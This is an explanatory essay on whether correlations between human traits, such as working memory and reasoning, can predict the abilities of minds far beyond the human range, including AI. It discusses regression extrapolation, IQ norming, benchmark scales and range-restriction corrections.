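# Predicting minds beyond the human range from differences between humans

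## The inference and a worked example

People differ in how many things they can keep in mind at once, in how fast they process information and in many other measurable ways. These differences correlate with differences in reasoning. For example, people with larger working memories do somewhat better, on average, on puzzles they have never seen before. Some writers on artificial intelligence and on genetic selection extrapolate from this finding to predict how well a mind would reason if its memory or speed were far outside the human range. The prediction may be only a loose expectation that more memory should help, or it may be a number, as when the physicist Stephen Hsu predicted IQs above 1,000 from genetic differences between people.

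Here, a *parameter* is a measurable property of a mind that could take other values, and the *human range* is the span of its values among living people.

### The steps

The inference runs like this:

1. A parameter varies among people.
2. In a sample of people, the parameter correlates with an outcome. Here the outcome is reasoning ability, meaning success on new problems that need little prior knowledge. Psychologists call it fluid intelligence.
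3. Someone fits a straight line to the sample, which gives the average outcome at each value of the parameter.
4. The same person reads the line off at a value that nobody has.

A researcher can check the variation, the correlation and the line against the people in the sample, but not the line's prediction for a value beyond the human range, because nobody in the sample has that value.

Interpolation is prediction inside the range of the data, and extrapolation is prediction outside it. Suppose a girl is 102 cm tall at age four and 138 cm at ten. The line through those two points has a slope of 6 cm per year, meaning that predicted height rises by 6 cm for each year of age. Interpolating to age seven gives 120 cm, which will probably be close. Extrapolating to age forty gives 318 cm. We know this is wrong because we have seen adults, but nobody has seen a mind that holds forty items, so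 we can't check a prediction about one in the same way.

The standard deviation (SD) is the usual measure of how spread out scores are. If scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about two thirds of people score within one SD of the average, and about one person in 44 scores more than two SDs above it. Measuring in SDs lets us compare things with different units, such as items remembered and puzzles solved.

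A correlation, written r, measures how closely two variables go together, from −1 through 0 to 1. To compute it, we multiply each person's distances from the average on the two measures, in SDs, and average the products over everyone. If each person were exactly one SD above or below the average on each measure, a correlation of .24 would mean that 62 people in 100 fall on the same side of the average on both measures and 38 fall on opposite sides. When both variables are in SDs, r is also the slope of the best-fitting line, so we can use it to predict one variable from the other.

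### Working memory capacity

Working memory is the small store that keeps information available for thought. According to the review *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, its contents last about 15 to 20 seconds unless the person rehearses them. George Miller put its capacity at about seven chunks, and Nelson Cowan later revised the figure to about four. A chunk is whatever the person treats as one unit, so the letters F, B and I may count as three chunks or one. *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) gives the everyday example that people easily repeat a sentence of four to six words a second after hearing it, but begin to struggle when the sentence becomes long and convoluted.

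Researchers often estimate the capacity, k, with a task called visual arrays. A handful of coloured squares appears for a fifth of a second and vanishes. After a short blank a second display appears, either identical or with one square changed in colour, and the participant has to report which. Someone who holds k of the N squares will notice a change with probability k/N and must otherwise guess. The estimate corrects for the guessing:

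k = N × (h − f) ÷ (1 − f)

where h is the share of changed displays that the person correctly reports as different, and f the share of unchanged displays that the person wrongly reports as different. With six squares, h = 0.7 and f = 0.2, k comes out at 3.75.

Psychologists disagree about what this number measures. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, a 2025 modelling paper, describes two camps. On the "slots" account, memory has a fixed number of places, roughly four, and whatever does not fit is lost. On the "resource" account, a person can store any number of items, but they all draw on one shared pool, so each further item makes the others less precise. A mind with k = 40 would therefore have ten times as many places as a person on the slots account, whereas on the resource account it would have a much larger pool, and "forty" would summarize how precisely it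 remembers. Many current models trace the limit to attention, though *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (2024) says that researchers still debate how to define and measure that attentional resource.

### A mind that holds forty items

In one sample of 256 undergraduates, k averaged 3.28 with an SD of 0.75. The students also took two other memory tasks and three reasoning tests, in which they completed visual patterns, continued number series and picked the odd one out among sets of letters. Memory and reasoning measures correlated at about .24 on average. The example below simplifies by using this average, which covers several pairs of tests, as the correlation between k and reasoning ability. The researchers collected the data to find out whether capacity causes the correlation, which is a separate question.

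Now take a mind with k = 40.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average, in items | 40 − 3.28 | 36.72 items |
| The same distance in SDs | 36.72 ÷ 0.75 | about 49 SD |
| Slope of the line | 0.24 ÷ 0.75 | 0.32 SD of reasoning per item |
| Predicted reasoning score | 0.32 × 36.72 | about 11.8 SD above average |

Within the sample, two students who differ by one item in k differ on average by about a third of an SD in reasoning. Individuals scatter widely around that average, so knowing a student's k reduces the typical error in guessing their reasoning score by only about 3%, compared with guessing the average for everybody.

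The students' scores all lie close to the left-hand end of the line. Their displays held between two and eight squares, and the researchers averaged the estimates over those seven sizes. Since nobody can remember more squares than a display contains, the highest possible average was five. The prediction therefore extends at least thirty-five items beyond the highest student score.

In a normal distribution, fewer than one person in 10³¹ would reach the predicted score of 11.8 SD above average. The correlation is weak, so the prediction is this high almost entirely because the mind is so far from the human average. Halving the correlation to .12 would still put the mind almost 6 SD above average, a level that roughly one person in half a billion would reach. With a target far enough away, almost any positive correlation yields an extreme prediction. The second decimal of r therefore matters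 less than whether the line continues beyond the human range at all. The remaining sections test the prediction of 11.8 SD.

### Who makes the inference and who rejects it

Hardly anyone writes out the calculation in this form, but the reasoning behind it is common. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) uses research on human expertise and intelligence to ask how far AI could exceed people. It draws on the psychologist Gary Klein, who observed that people's mental simulations tend to involve about three causal factors and six changes of state, and guessed that working memory sets this limit. If so, an AI with a larger working memory might build much more detailed simulations. It might also master more complicated material in one go, since people with larger working memories tend to learn faster.

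Sotala gives two reasons to expect the benefits of intelligence to continue beyond the human range. First, greater ability keeps helping people up to the top of that range. In a long-running American study of people in the top 1% of ability, 32% of the top quarter of that group earned doctorates, against 20% of the bottom quarter. Second, the constraints on human brains, such as the width of the birth canal and the energy that neurons consume, have no evident connection with the point at which extra intelligence stops being useful, so it would be a coincidence if the two limits fell in the same place. This seems right, but it doesn't show how quickly the benefits would grow. Sotala expects sharply diminishing returns somewhere but does not know where, and a curve that flattens at k = 8 would fit the argument as well as one that climbs to 40.

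Nick Bostrom (2014), in the chapter *Forms of Superintelligence* of *Superintelligence*, describes "quality superintelligence", a system at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". He lists larger working memory among the advantages digital minds could have. People hold four or five chunks of information at once, and a mind that held more might intuitively grasp some complex relationships that people can only work through by plodding calculation. Bostrom does not estimate the size of the gain, and he acknowledges that nobody has experience of intelligence above the top of the present human distribution.

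*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on the same chapter, suggests thinking of a separate curve for each task, showing how performance rises with a given kind of intelligence. A curve that gives the outcome at each value of a parameter is called a dose-response curve, and the straight line in the example is the simplest kind. In the post's example of finding a fact on the internet, a person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times faster, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster than one. The post leaves open how search speed would rise with IQ.

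Some psychologists who have looked at drugs for attention and memory reject the premise that more of a mental trait generally means better performance. They think evolution has already balanced each trait against its drawbacks, so increasing one can hurt performance on the same task or a different one.

Another objection concerns the outcome the line predicts. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that general intelligence is the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and that any method of reducing this ability to one number is arbitrary. They write that IQ-style puzzles correlate with some broader capacity at best "in one species". If they are right, the line could still accurately predict the puzzle score for k = 40, but we could not infer from that score what else such a mind could do.

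### Parameters that do not vary

People differ in k, and a mind with k = 40 has more of the same thing. Many of the advantages that writers imagine for non-human minds instead involve a parameter that has the same value in every person. For example, Sotala considers an AI with several streams of attention, in which a main stream tracks the overall question while others work on parts of it. Bostrom mentions minds that can copy themselves, and minds with built-in machinery for engineering or programming comparable to the machinery people have for vision.

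We can't make this inference for a parameter that has the same value in everyone. Computing a correlation means dividing by the SD of each variable, and this parameter's SD is zero. However large the sample, there is no correlation and no line to extend.

The remaining method is analogy, which both authors use. Sotala uses teams of forecasters who shared information as a stand-in for parallel attention, and compares them with individuals who had similar training. Their forecasts were measured by Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2, with 0.5 for random guessing. Teams did better by 0.05 to 0.10 points in the first year of the tournament and by 0.02 to 0.08 in the second. Sotala suspects that a single mind with several streams of attention would gain more, because team members had to read the same background material separately and could share what they knew only as fast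 as they could write and read. Sotala may be right, but teams also gain from pooling the judgments of different people, whose errors partly cancel, and a single mind might not have that benefit.

People with congenital amusia cannot recognise simple tunes yet perform normally in most other respects, so ordinary musical perception must depend on specialised circuits as well as general brainpower. Bostrom infers that there could be talents that no human has and that would be very useful to a mind that had them. The example makes such talents plausible but gives no way to estimate how useful any one of them would be, because the effect of losing a known ability is little guide to the value of an unknown one.

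The two sorts of parameter are not cleanly separate, and working memory may belong partly to both. Sotala warns that human working memory is unlike a computer's memory chips, since adding chips to a machine that simulated a brain would not enlarge the simulated brain's working memory. Differences between people may instead reflect how well they separate relevant from irrelevant information, which could depend on how the brain's networks are organised. So it may be impossible to build a mind with k = 40 just by increasing whatever makes one student's k higher than another's. The builder might have to change something all 256 students share, and the slope of 0.32 SD per item comes entirely from people who share it.

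## Checking that both scales extend beyond humans

The prediction extends a memory scale and a reasoning scale far beyond any student's score. The memory target, 49 SD above average, converts back into forty items, and we know what it would mean for a mind to hold that many. A reasoning score 11.8 SD above average is harder to convert back into something a mind could do.

### How an IQ score is made

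The makers of an IQ test first give it to a reference sample, a group chosen to resemble the population. Someone who takes the test later gets a raw score, the number of points earned. The makers find what share of the reference sample scored lower, then look up the point on a normal curve with the same share below it. They label the curve so that its average is 100 and its SD is 15. A person who outscores 84% of the sample is one SD above average and gets 115, and a person who outscores 97.7% gets 130. Macmillan's *Standardized scoring of Wechsler IQ tests* explains that IQ scores form a bell curve because of this conversion. Some publishers skip the ranking. Riot IQ's *How to calculate IQ* describes subtracting the sample's average from the raw score on each subtest and dividing by the sample's SD.

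Psychologists call such scores norm-referenced because they give a person's place among other people rather than an amount of anything. The same score can stand for different performances. On one pattern-completion subtest of the Wechsler test for children, a child who has just turned six needs 21 points for a scaled score of 19, and a child who has just turned nine needs 27.

If scores follow the normal curve all the way out, very high ones are extremely rare:

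| Distance above average | IQ | Expected frequency | People to test to find about ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 SD | 160 | 1 in 32,000 | 320,000 |
| 5 SD | 175 | 1 in 3.5 million | 35 million |
| 7 SD | 205 | 1 in 780 billion | 7.8 trillion |

Reference samples are much smaller than this. The Wechsler test's sample had 2,200 children, and only 16 of them scored 150 or more on any of the test's composite scales. Even if all eight billion living people took a test, the best performer would rank only about 6.3 SD above average, an IQ of about 195. Ranking people therefore cannot produce an IQ of 277, which is 11.8 SD above average.

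Test publishers print scores higher than any in their data. *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019) raised the top composite score on the Wechsler test to 210, which about one child in nine trillion would reach if scores followed a normal curve. In its sample of 108 highly gifted children, the highest full-scale IQ was 162 and the highest score on any composite was 180. The scores above 180 come from the assumed curve.

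Tests also have ceilings. Suppose a reasoning test has 36 puzzles, and students solve 22 on average with an SD of 5. Full marks are then only 2.8 SD above average, and a mind 11.8 SD above average would have to solve 81 puzzles, which is more than the test contains. If the makers added puzzles, the meaning of a score of 81 would depend on which ones they added, because easy puzzles would raise nearly everyone's score and very hard ones would raise almost nobody's. So on a norm-referenced scale, "11.8 SD better at reasoning" does not describe any performance we could look for.

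### Scales that do not rank people

A count of items avoids the problem. The formula for k works for displays of any size, so we could show sixty squares to a mind with k = 40. If it wrongly reported a change on 20% of unchanged displays, it should detect about 73% of actual changes. This assumes the slots account. On the resource account, the estimate would also depend on how much the new colour differed from the old one.

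Reasoning has no obvious unit to count. Psychologists instead use item response models, which place test-takers and puzzles on one scale. In a simple version, the chance that someone with ability C solves a puzzle of difficulty D is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a, the slope, says how sharply success depends on ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. With a slope of 1, it is 73% for someone one unit above the difficulty and 88% for someone two units above.

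The prediction can be expressed as success rates on puzzles. If zero is the average student and one unit is the students' SD, a mind at 11.8 would have an even chance on puzzles that the average student would solve about once in 130,000 attempts with a slope of 1, or about once in 18 billion with a slope of 2. The same 11.8 therefore describes very different minds depending on the slope, which would have to be estimated for puzzles that hardly any student can solve.

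One solution is to use test-takers of intermediate ability to connect the easy puzzles with the hard ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this for AI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so they fixed both by reference to one benchmark. On this scale, GPT-4's ability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65. To interpret the gap of 1.05, they related the scale to how long people take to do tasks that the models can complete. By their formula for this relationship, GPT-5 could complete tasks that take people about 48 times as long as those GPT-4 could complete.

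Extending such a scale upward assumes that one number describes ability well enough and that each step overlaps with the next. Ho and colleagues acknowledge problems with both assumptions. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. The hardest benchmarks probably appear harder than they are because few models had scored well on them. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which uses a similar model to adjust AI prices for quality, found only ten benchmarks suitable for linking older models with newer ones. A puzzle that nobody has solved can be placed above everyone tested, but the data do not determine how far above.

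The ADeLe Team objects that these scales still depend on a population, because adding new models or benchmarks can shift everyone's position. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) present the team's alternative in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a version of which *Nature* published in 2026. They wrote descriptions of how much a question demands of each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, from level 0 (nothing) to level 5 and above. A language model then used the descriptions to rate 16,108 questions. A system's score for each ability is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, and adding or removing other models would not change that score.

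The scales are meant to have a true zero, so that level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. But the spacing between levels still depends on human performance. As a rule of thumb, Zhou and colleagues assumed that about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) answers a question at level *l* correctly. At level 11 that is one person in ten billion, and fewer than ten billion people are alive. Beyond that, the spacing would have to be based on the written descriptions alone, which don't distinguish levels above 5.

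The spacing may also be uneven lower down. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) used language models to estimate, from existing test results, what share of the world's population would answer each question correctly. If the rule of thumb were right, success would become ten times rarer with each level. The estimated factor was instead about 32 for volume (how long a task takes), 5 for knowledge and 1 for comprehension. Going up four levels would then make success a million times rarer on the first scale, about 700 times rarer on the second and no rarer on the third. These figures are rough because nobody tested the world's population. When the researchers checked the method on groups with known results, the typical error was 3 to 4 percentage points on one set of tests and 12 to 16 on another. Still, such large differences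 between the scales make it risky to assume that level 12 is as far above level 11 as level 2 is above level 1.

### Chunks and tokens

The memory scale has a different problem when the mind is a machine. Language models have no k, but they have a context window, the amount of text a model can draw on while producing an answer, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, supports up to 10 million tokens. If we put 10 million into the students' line in place of k, the line predicts that the model will reason 3.2 million SD better than the average student.

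Part of the problem is that tokens and chunks are different kinds of unit. What counts as a chunk depends on what a person has learned, so the letters F, B and I become one chunk for someone who learns that they name an agency. Developers fix the list of tokens before they train a model, so a model that learns about the FBI still receives the letters in the same pieces as before. *Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory* (2022) describes people and language models as having "radically different chunk sizes and representational units". Tokens can't be converted to chunks at a fixed rate, because the number of tokens in a chunk varies with the person and the subject.

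Many writers on AI nevertheless treat the window as working memory. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, defines it that way. The survey *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025) points out that the window and working memory both hold recent material for the task at hand, and that new input displaces the old in both. It says the size of the window sets the capacity of the memory. *Cognitive Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a larger window helps a model keep track of several threads in a conversation, much as we would expect a larger working memory to do.

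The case against the analogy is that human working memory does more than store things. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) defines it, as psychologists do, as a limited store under active control, which selects, maintains and transforms what a task needs. By that standard, an ordinary context window is a "passive, read-only buffer". "Read-only" seems too strong, since a model adds its own output to the window and can work through a problem there step by step. But the window's length measures only how much text fits, not how much of it the model can use at once. *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, which accepts the analogy, makes the same distinction by comparing the advertised length to the 256 terabytes of memory that a computer can address when it has only 16 gigabytes installed.

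Studies of reading suggest that the two limits have something in common. *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like* (2022) found that models matched human reading behaviour better when the researchers deleted the more distant context, though it warns that other differences between models and people might explain the result. This supports the idea that people work with less context than models do. The context window does some of the job of working memory, but its length is not a value of k. Zhou and colleagues also consider working memory "not very insightful" as a category for AI systems.

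### Whether a test measures the same thing in a machine

We could instead give machines and people the same memory task and compare their scores. *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023) was an early attempt to study a language model's capacity by experiment. But the comparison works only if the same score reflects the same ability in both groups, a condition called measurement invariance. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) compare ignoring this condition to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

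To test for invariance, researchers model each answer as

score = intercept + loading × ability + noise

Researchers estimate the intercept and the loading separately for people and machines. If the loadings match, an extra unit of ability raises the score equally in both groups. If the intercepts match too, people and machines with the same ability get the same score on average, and we can compare their levels of ability.

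Language models have done badly on such checks. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found substantially different loadings in models and people. *GYROval* (2026) reports a larger study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 questionnaires. People who agree that they are talkative tend to disagree that they are quiet, so their answers to oppositely worded statements correlated at −.69 to −.82. In the models the correlations were +.61 to +.81, mostly because a model inclined to agree would agree with both statements.

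These were questionnaires about personality and attitudes. A reasoning puzzle has a right answer, so a habit of agreeing matters less, and the results don't show that reasoning tests fail in the same way. Some researchers also consider strict invariance too demanding, and *GYROval* notes that one widely used measure of human values fails it across countries. Some evidence even suggests that people and models share a scale of difficulty. Romero and colleagues cite work on simple tasks, such as additions and anagrams, in which the features that made a problem harder for people also made models more likely to fail. But *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) warns that AI systems combine vast knowledge with surprising gaps, so there is "no safe common foundation" for assuming that they resemble people elsewhere.

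Invariance is also a relation between groups. Researchers can estimate loadings from many models, but not from a single mind with k = 40. We could only check whether that mind finds the same puzzles hard as people do.

### More ability, amount unknown

A defender of the prediction could stop relying on the exact number and keep only its direction. If an elephant pushes the needle of a bathroom scale to the end of the dial, we learn that it is heavier than anyone the scale was built for, even though we can't read its weight. In the same way, 11.8 SD might just mean "better than any student".

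This reply is reasonable, but it depends on the test measuring the right thing. *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, recounts his example of an AI with an IQ of 6,455. That AI might contain only special-purpose algorithms for answering IQ questions, in which case even the predicted direction would hold only for IQ questions.

If the line keeps rising, a mind whose memory works like ours but holds forty items should get nearly everything right on the students' reasoning tests and solve some harder puzzles that none of them can. We can no longer say that it would be twice as far above average as a mind predicted to score 5.9 SD, because neither distance has a fixed meaning without an item response scale or something like it. The students' data don't even support predicting that a longer context window would raise a language model's score, because k was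 never measured in tokens.

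## Estimating the correlation and correcting for restricted range

The prediction of 11.8 SD is a distance of 49 SD multiplied by a correlation of .24. Doubling the correlation would double the prediction, and psychologists have published estimates of the correlation almost four times as high.

### Estimates from .24 to .90

In 1990 Patrick Kyllonen and Raymond Christal gave memory and reasoning tests to four large groups of US Air Force recruits. Scientific American's *Working Memory and Fluid Reasoning* describes one of the memory tasks. A computer briefly showed three letters, such as H, N and C, then an instruction such as "add 4", and the recruit had to answer L, R, G. Moving one letter four places along the alphabet is easy, but doing it while remembering the others is hard. Memory and reasoning correlated at .80 to .90, and the paper's title described reasoning ability as "little more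 than" working memory capacity.

These correlations are between latent factors, not test scores. A test score mixes the ability of interest with other things, such as lucky guesses, lapses of attention and skills that only one test requires. Researchers who want to separate them give each person several memory tests and several reasoning tests. They assume that one hidden ability, the latent factor, explains why the memory tests correlate with each other, and that another does the same for the reasoning tests. Then they estimate the correlation between the two hidden abilities. In the simplest case,

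observed r = latent r × √(q₁ × q₂)

where q₁ and q₂ are the shares of the variance (the squared SD) in each test's scores that come from the ability it is meant to measure.

The difference can be large. Among the 256 students, the three reasoning tests correlated with each other at only .30 on average. If a single reasoning ability explains that figure, it accounts for about 30% of the variance in each test. If the memory tests measured capacity perfectly, the observed .24 would mean a latent correlation of .24 ÷ √.30, or about .44. If they were as impure as the reasoning tests, the latent correlation would be .24 ÷ .30, or .80. So the low correlation in the students and the high one in the recruits may reflect much the same relationship.

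*Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) reviews the estimates that followed. In 1999 Engle and colleagues used tasks in which people had to remember items while doing sums, reading or counting, and found a latent correlation of .59 with reasoning. In 2005 Ackerman and colleagues averaged results from 86 samples and found a correlation of .48 between memory and intelligence. The same year, Kane and colleagues used only the 14 data sets that had latent factors for fluid intelligence and found .72, with single data sets ranging from .41 to 1.00. Also that year, Oberauer and colleagues reanalysed Ackerman's data, fixing what they saw as errors of method, and found a latent correlation of .85, nearly twice Ackerman's figure.

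Some of the high estimates may be inflated because the tests overlap. Hagemann and colleagues point out that Kyllonen and Christal's reasoning tests included arithmetic problems, such as working out someone's average working day from a weekly total. Some of their memory tests also required arithmetic, for instance finding A when A = B ÷ 2, B = C − 4 and C = 8. A recruit who was good at arithmetic would do well on both, whatever the size of their working memory.

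Time limits also affect the correlation. Adam Chuderski gave memory and reasoning tests to 1,377 people aged 15 to 46. Scientific American reports that working memory explained all of the variance in reasoning among those who had 20 minutes for the reasoning tests, but 38% among those who had an hour, which corresponds to a correlation of about .62. People with more time can try one idea after another, or draw a diagram instead of keeping everything in their heads. The correlation therefore has no single correct value, since it depends partly on the conditions under which people reason. The 256 students had ten minutes for 18 pattern puzzles, so their scores probably depended on memory more than they would have without a time limit.

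Here is what each estimate would predict for a mind 49 SD above average in capacity:

| Estimate | Correlation | Predicted reasoning for k = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| The 256 students, single tests | .24 | 11.8 SD |
| Ackerman and colleagues | .48 | 23.5 SD |
| Engle and colleagues | .59 | 28.9 SD |
| Kane and colleagues | .72 | 35.3 SD |
| Oberauer and colleagues | .85 | 41.6 SD |
| Kyllonen and Christal | .80 to .90 | 39 to 44 SD |

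The choice of study alone changes the prediction from about 12 SD to about 42. These figures are not quite right, because the table combines latent correlations with an SD of 0.75 items, which includes noise. Latent correlations should be combined with the smaller SD of error-free scores. If 64% of the variance in the students' k scores reflects real differences in capacity, the error-free SD is 0.75 × √.64, or 0.60 items, and forty items is 61 SD above average instead of 49. With a latent correlation of .85, the prediction rises from 42 SD to 52, and it is now in SDs of error-free reasoning ability instead of SDs of test scores.

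A latent correlation is the better choice for predicting how well a mind reasons, because we don't care about the noise in a ten-minute test. But a higher correlation doesn't make the extrapolation safer. It means that the students lie closer to the line, but even if they all lay exactly on it, they would give no information about where it goes after k = 5.

### How a narrow sample weakens a correlation

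A correlation also depends on how much the people in the sample differ. Suppose that children grow 6 cm a year between the ages of four and ten, as the girl in the earlier example did, and that the heights of children of exactly the same age have an SD of 5 cm. In a school with equal numbers of children at every age from four to ten, age and height would correlate at about .90. In a single class, where the oldest child is one year older than the youngest, they would correlate at about .33. The children in that class grow just as fast, but 6 cm is not much compared with the differences between children of the same age, so knowing a classmate's age in months helps little in guessing their height.

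If we plot every child in the school as a dot, with age along the bottom and height up the side, the dots form a long band that rises to the right. If we then cover everything except a strip one year wide, the remaining dots look like a shapeless cloud, although the line through them has the same slope as before.

Psychologists call this range restriction. It probably affected the sample of 256 students, since universities admit few people with very low test scores. The researchers also dropped 49 students whose accuracy with the coloured squares was no better than chance, which would have removed many of the lowest values of k.

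If we know how widely a parameter varies in the whole population, we can estimate what the correlation would have been there. Let u be the SD of the parameter in the population divided by its SD in the sample. The corrected correlation is

r_c = r·u ÷ √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

This version is for direct selection, in which only the parameter determined who got into the sample. To derive the formula, we measure reasoning in sample SDs, so its variance in the sample is 1. The line accounts for r² of this variance, and the scatter around the line accounts for 1 − r². In the population, the parameter varies u times as widely. If the line and the scatter are the same there, the line's part of the variance grows to r²u² and the scatter's part stays at 1 − r². The total, r²u² + 1 − r², is the expression under the square root. The population correlation is the SD of the line's part, r·u, divided by the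 SD of the total.

In the school, ages vary six times as widely as in the class. Putting r = .33 and u = 6 into the formula gives .90, which is right. For the students, suppose that k has an SD of 1.125 items in the general population, so that u = 1.5. Then

r_c = 0.24 × 1.5 ÷ √(1 + 0.0576 × 1.25) = 0.36 ÷ 1.035 ≈ 0.35

The derivation assumes that the relation is a straight line over the whole population and that the scatter around the line is equally wide everywhere. The estimate of .35 is too high if people who never went to university scatter more widely around the line than students do, and too low if their reasoning rises more steeply with k than students' does.

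A university doesn't admit people by their k, so much of the selection was indirect. That can bias the result in ways the simple formula doesn't correct for. For example, applicants with poor memories may get in only if they are unusually good at reasoning. Memory and reasoning would then be less closely related among admitted students than among people in general.

### The dispute over correcting too much

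Psychologists who study hiring have argued for years about how large this correction should be. An employer wants to know how well a test predicts job performance among applicants, but can observe performance only among the people it hired. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 estimates became the standard. They put the correlation between tests of general mental ability and job performance at .51, after correcting for range restriction and for errors in rating performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues cut the figure to .31 in a 2022 reanalysis, which they summarise in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023). They also list a more recent estimate of .23.

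Sackett and colleagues accept the formulas but object to the values of u that researchers put into them. In a predictive study, researchers test applicants and later rate the ones who got the job, so they can calculate u by comparing the two groups. In a concurrent study, researchers test current employees, and usually nobody knows how the applicants would have scored. About 80% of the studies are concurrent, but earlier reviewers applied the average u from predictive studies to all studies. Sackett and colleagues argue that this corrects far too much, because the employer almost never used the test in question to choose its current employees, so their scores should vary nearly as widely as those of applicants. They recommend making no correction where no good estimate of u exists.

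Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, call this recommendation sweeping and say the evidence for it is thin. An employer may have hired people with another test that measures much the same thing. They cite a 1984 review in which concurrent and predictive studies found roughly equal correlations, which would be surprising if restriction were much stronger in predictive studies. They also point out that employees' scores vary much less than applicants' on cognitive tests, though only slightly less on personality tests. When the applicants' SD is missing, they would estimate it from national applicant data and reduce it a little, because the applicants for any one job are more alike than applicants in general.

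The typical value of u is about 1.1 for Sackett's side and 1.3 to 1.4 for Oh's. A u of 1.1 raises the students' correlation from .24 to .26, and a u of 1.4 raises it to .33. The disagreement is hard to settle because the applicants' scores are missing, and Oh and colleagues seem right that missing scores are no evidence of a small restriction. But someone could still test the applicants to find out which side is right.

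### Why the correction cannot reach forty items

We could try to treat the whole human species as a restricted sample of possible minds and correct for that. In an imaginary population where the SD of k is 49 times the SD among the students, a mind with forty items is only one SD above average. With r = .24 and u = 49, the formula gives .997, which would mean that memory predicts reasoning almost perfectly across all possible minds.

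But this result comes from the assumptions, not the data. The derivation assumes that the line stays straight and the scatter stays constant, so as u grows, the variance explained by the line grows without limit and the scatter becomes negligible by comparison. Any correlation above zero gets close to 1 if u is large enough. Even r = .02, which is practically no relationship, becomes .70 at u = 49.

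Suppose we use the class of schoolchildren to estimate the correlation between age and height among people aged four to eighty. Ages vary 76 times as widely in that population, so the formula gives a correlation of more than .999. But if people grow 6 cm a year until sixteen and then stop, with the same scatter as before, the correlation is about .54. The correction worked for the school because children grow at a steady rate between four and ten, but it fails for the whole population because adults don't grow, and we couldn't have learned that from the class.

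The correction also doesn't change the prediction for k = 40 when we apply it consistently. Oh and colleagues note that direct selection affects correlations but not the slope of the line. With u = 1.5, the corrected correlation is .35, but the SD of k also grows from 0.75 to 1.125 items. If the average stays the same, forty items is now about 33 SD above it instead of 49. The line then predicts a reasoning score 11.3 SD above average, measured in SDs of the wider population. Those SDs are slightly larger than the students', and converting the score back to student SDs gives 11.8 again, because the slope is still 0.32 student SDs per item.

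Multiplying the corrected correlation (.35) by the uncorrected distance (49 SD) gives 17 SD. This looks like an improved estimate, but it is a mistake because the two numbers refer to different populations.

### Parameters that hardly vary

Because of range restriction, a parameter can also matter a great deal and yet barely correlate with anything. Suppose the students' k had an SD of 0.075 items instead of 0.75, and each extra item still went with 0.32 SD of reasoning. The correlation would be about .02. In a sample of 256 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to .12 in either direction, so the researchers would probably conclude that capacity had nothing to do with reasoning.

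If the SD is zero, as it is for the number of streams of attention, the correlation is undefined, however large the effect. As far as anyone knows, a second stream might double a person's reasoning ability, do nothing or cause constant confusion, and the test results of living people would be the same in all three cases.

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that most of what makes people intelligent is like this. His argument starts from the fact that complex organs need many genes to work together. Suppose an eye needed five genes, for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and each gene were present in 20% of people. Only one person in 3,125 would have a complete eye. Natural selection can therefore build a complex organ only from parts that nearly everybody already has, and nearly everybody ends up with the finished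 organ too. Yudkowsky concludes that differences between people are a "surface froth" on a much larger body of shared machinery, and that AI researchers should study the machinery.

We can roughly check this with brain size. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives its correlation with IQ as about .3, but warns that childhood nutrition and other factors could explain part of it. The SD of human brain size is about 10% of the average. A chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the size of ours, or 7.5 SD below the human average, so the regression line predicts a score 2.25 SD below average, an IQ of 66. But people with an IQ of 66 can usually hold a conversation, which no chimpanzee can do. The line misses most of the difference between the species, presumably because most of that difference comes from things all people share and chimpanzees lack. This supports Yudkowsky's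 view that features that don't vary among humans can have very large effects.

### Do small differences hide large returns?

One might also infer that if small tweaks to the brain are enough to separate Einstein from a "village idiot", changing it more than nature does would bring enormous gains. In the essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky draws a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the idiot and Einstein all near the left-hand end. He puts the last two almost together because, he says, they have the same brain structures and differ at most by some "engine tweaks". AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* describes a related inference, that AI developers would need little effort to get from the idiot's level to Einstein's.

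*Scaling laws vs individual differences* describes a similar puzzle in terms of machine learning. AI systems generally have to become much larger before their performance improves noticeably, whereas people with brains of similar size differ greatly in ability. It suggests that people differ this much because small differences in how brains are organised have large effects.

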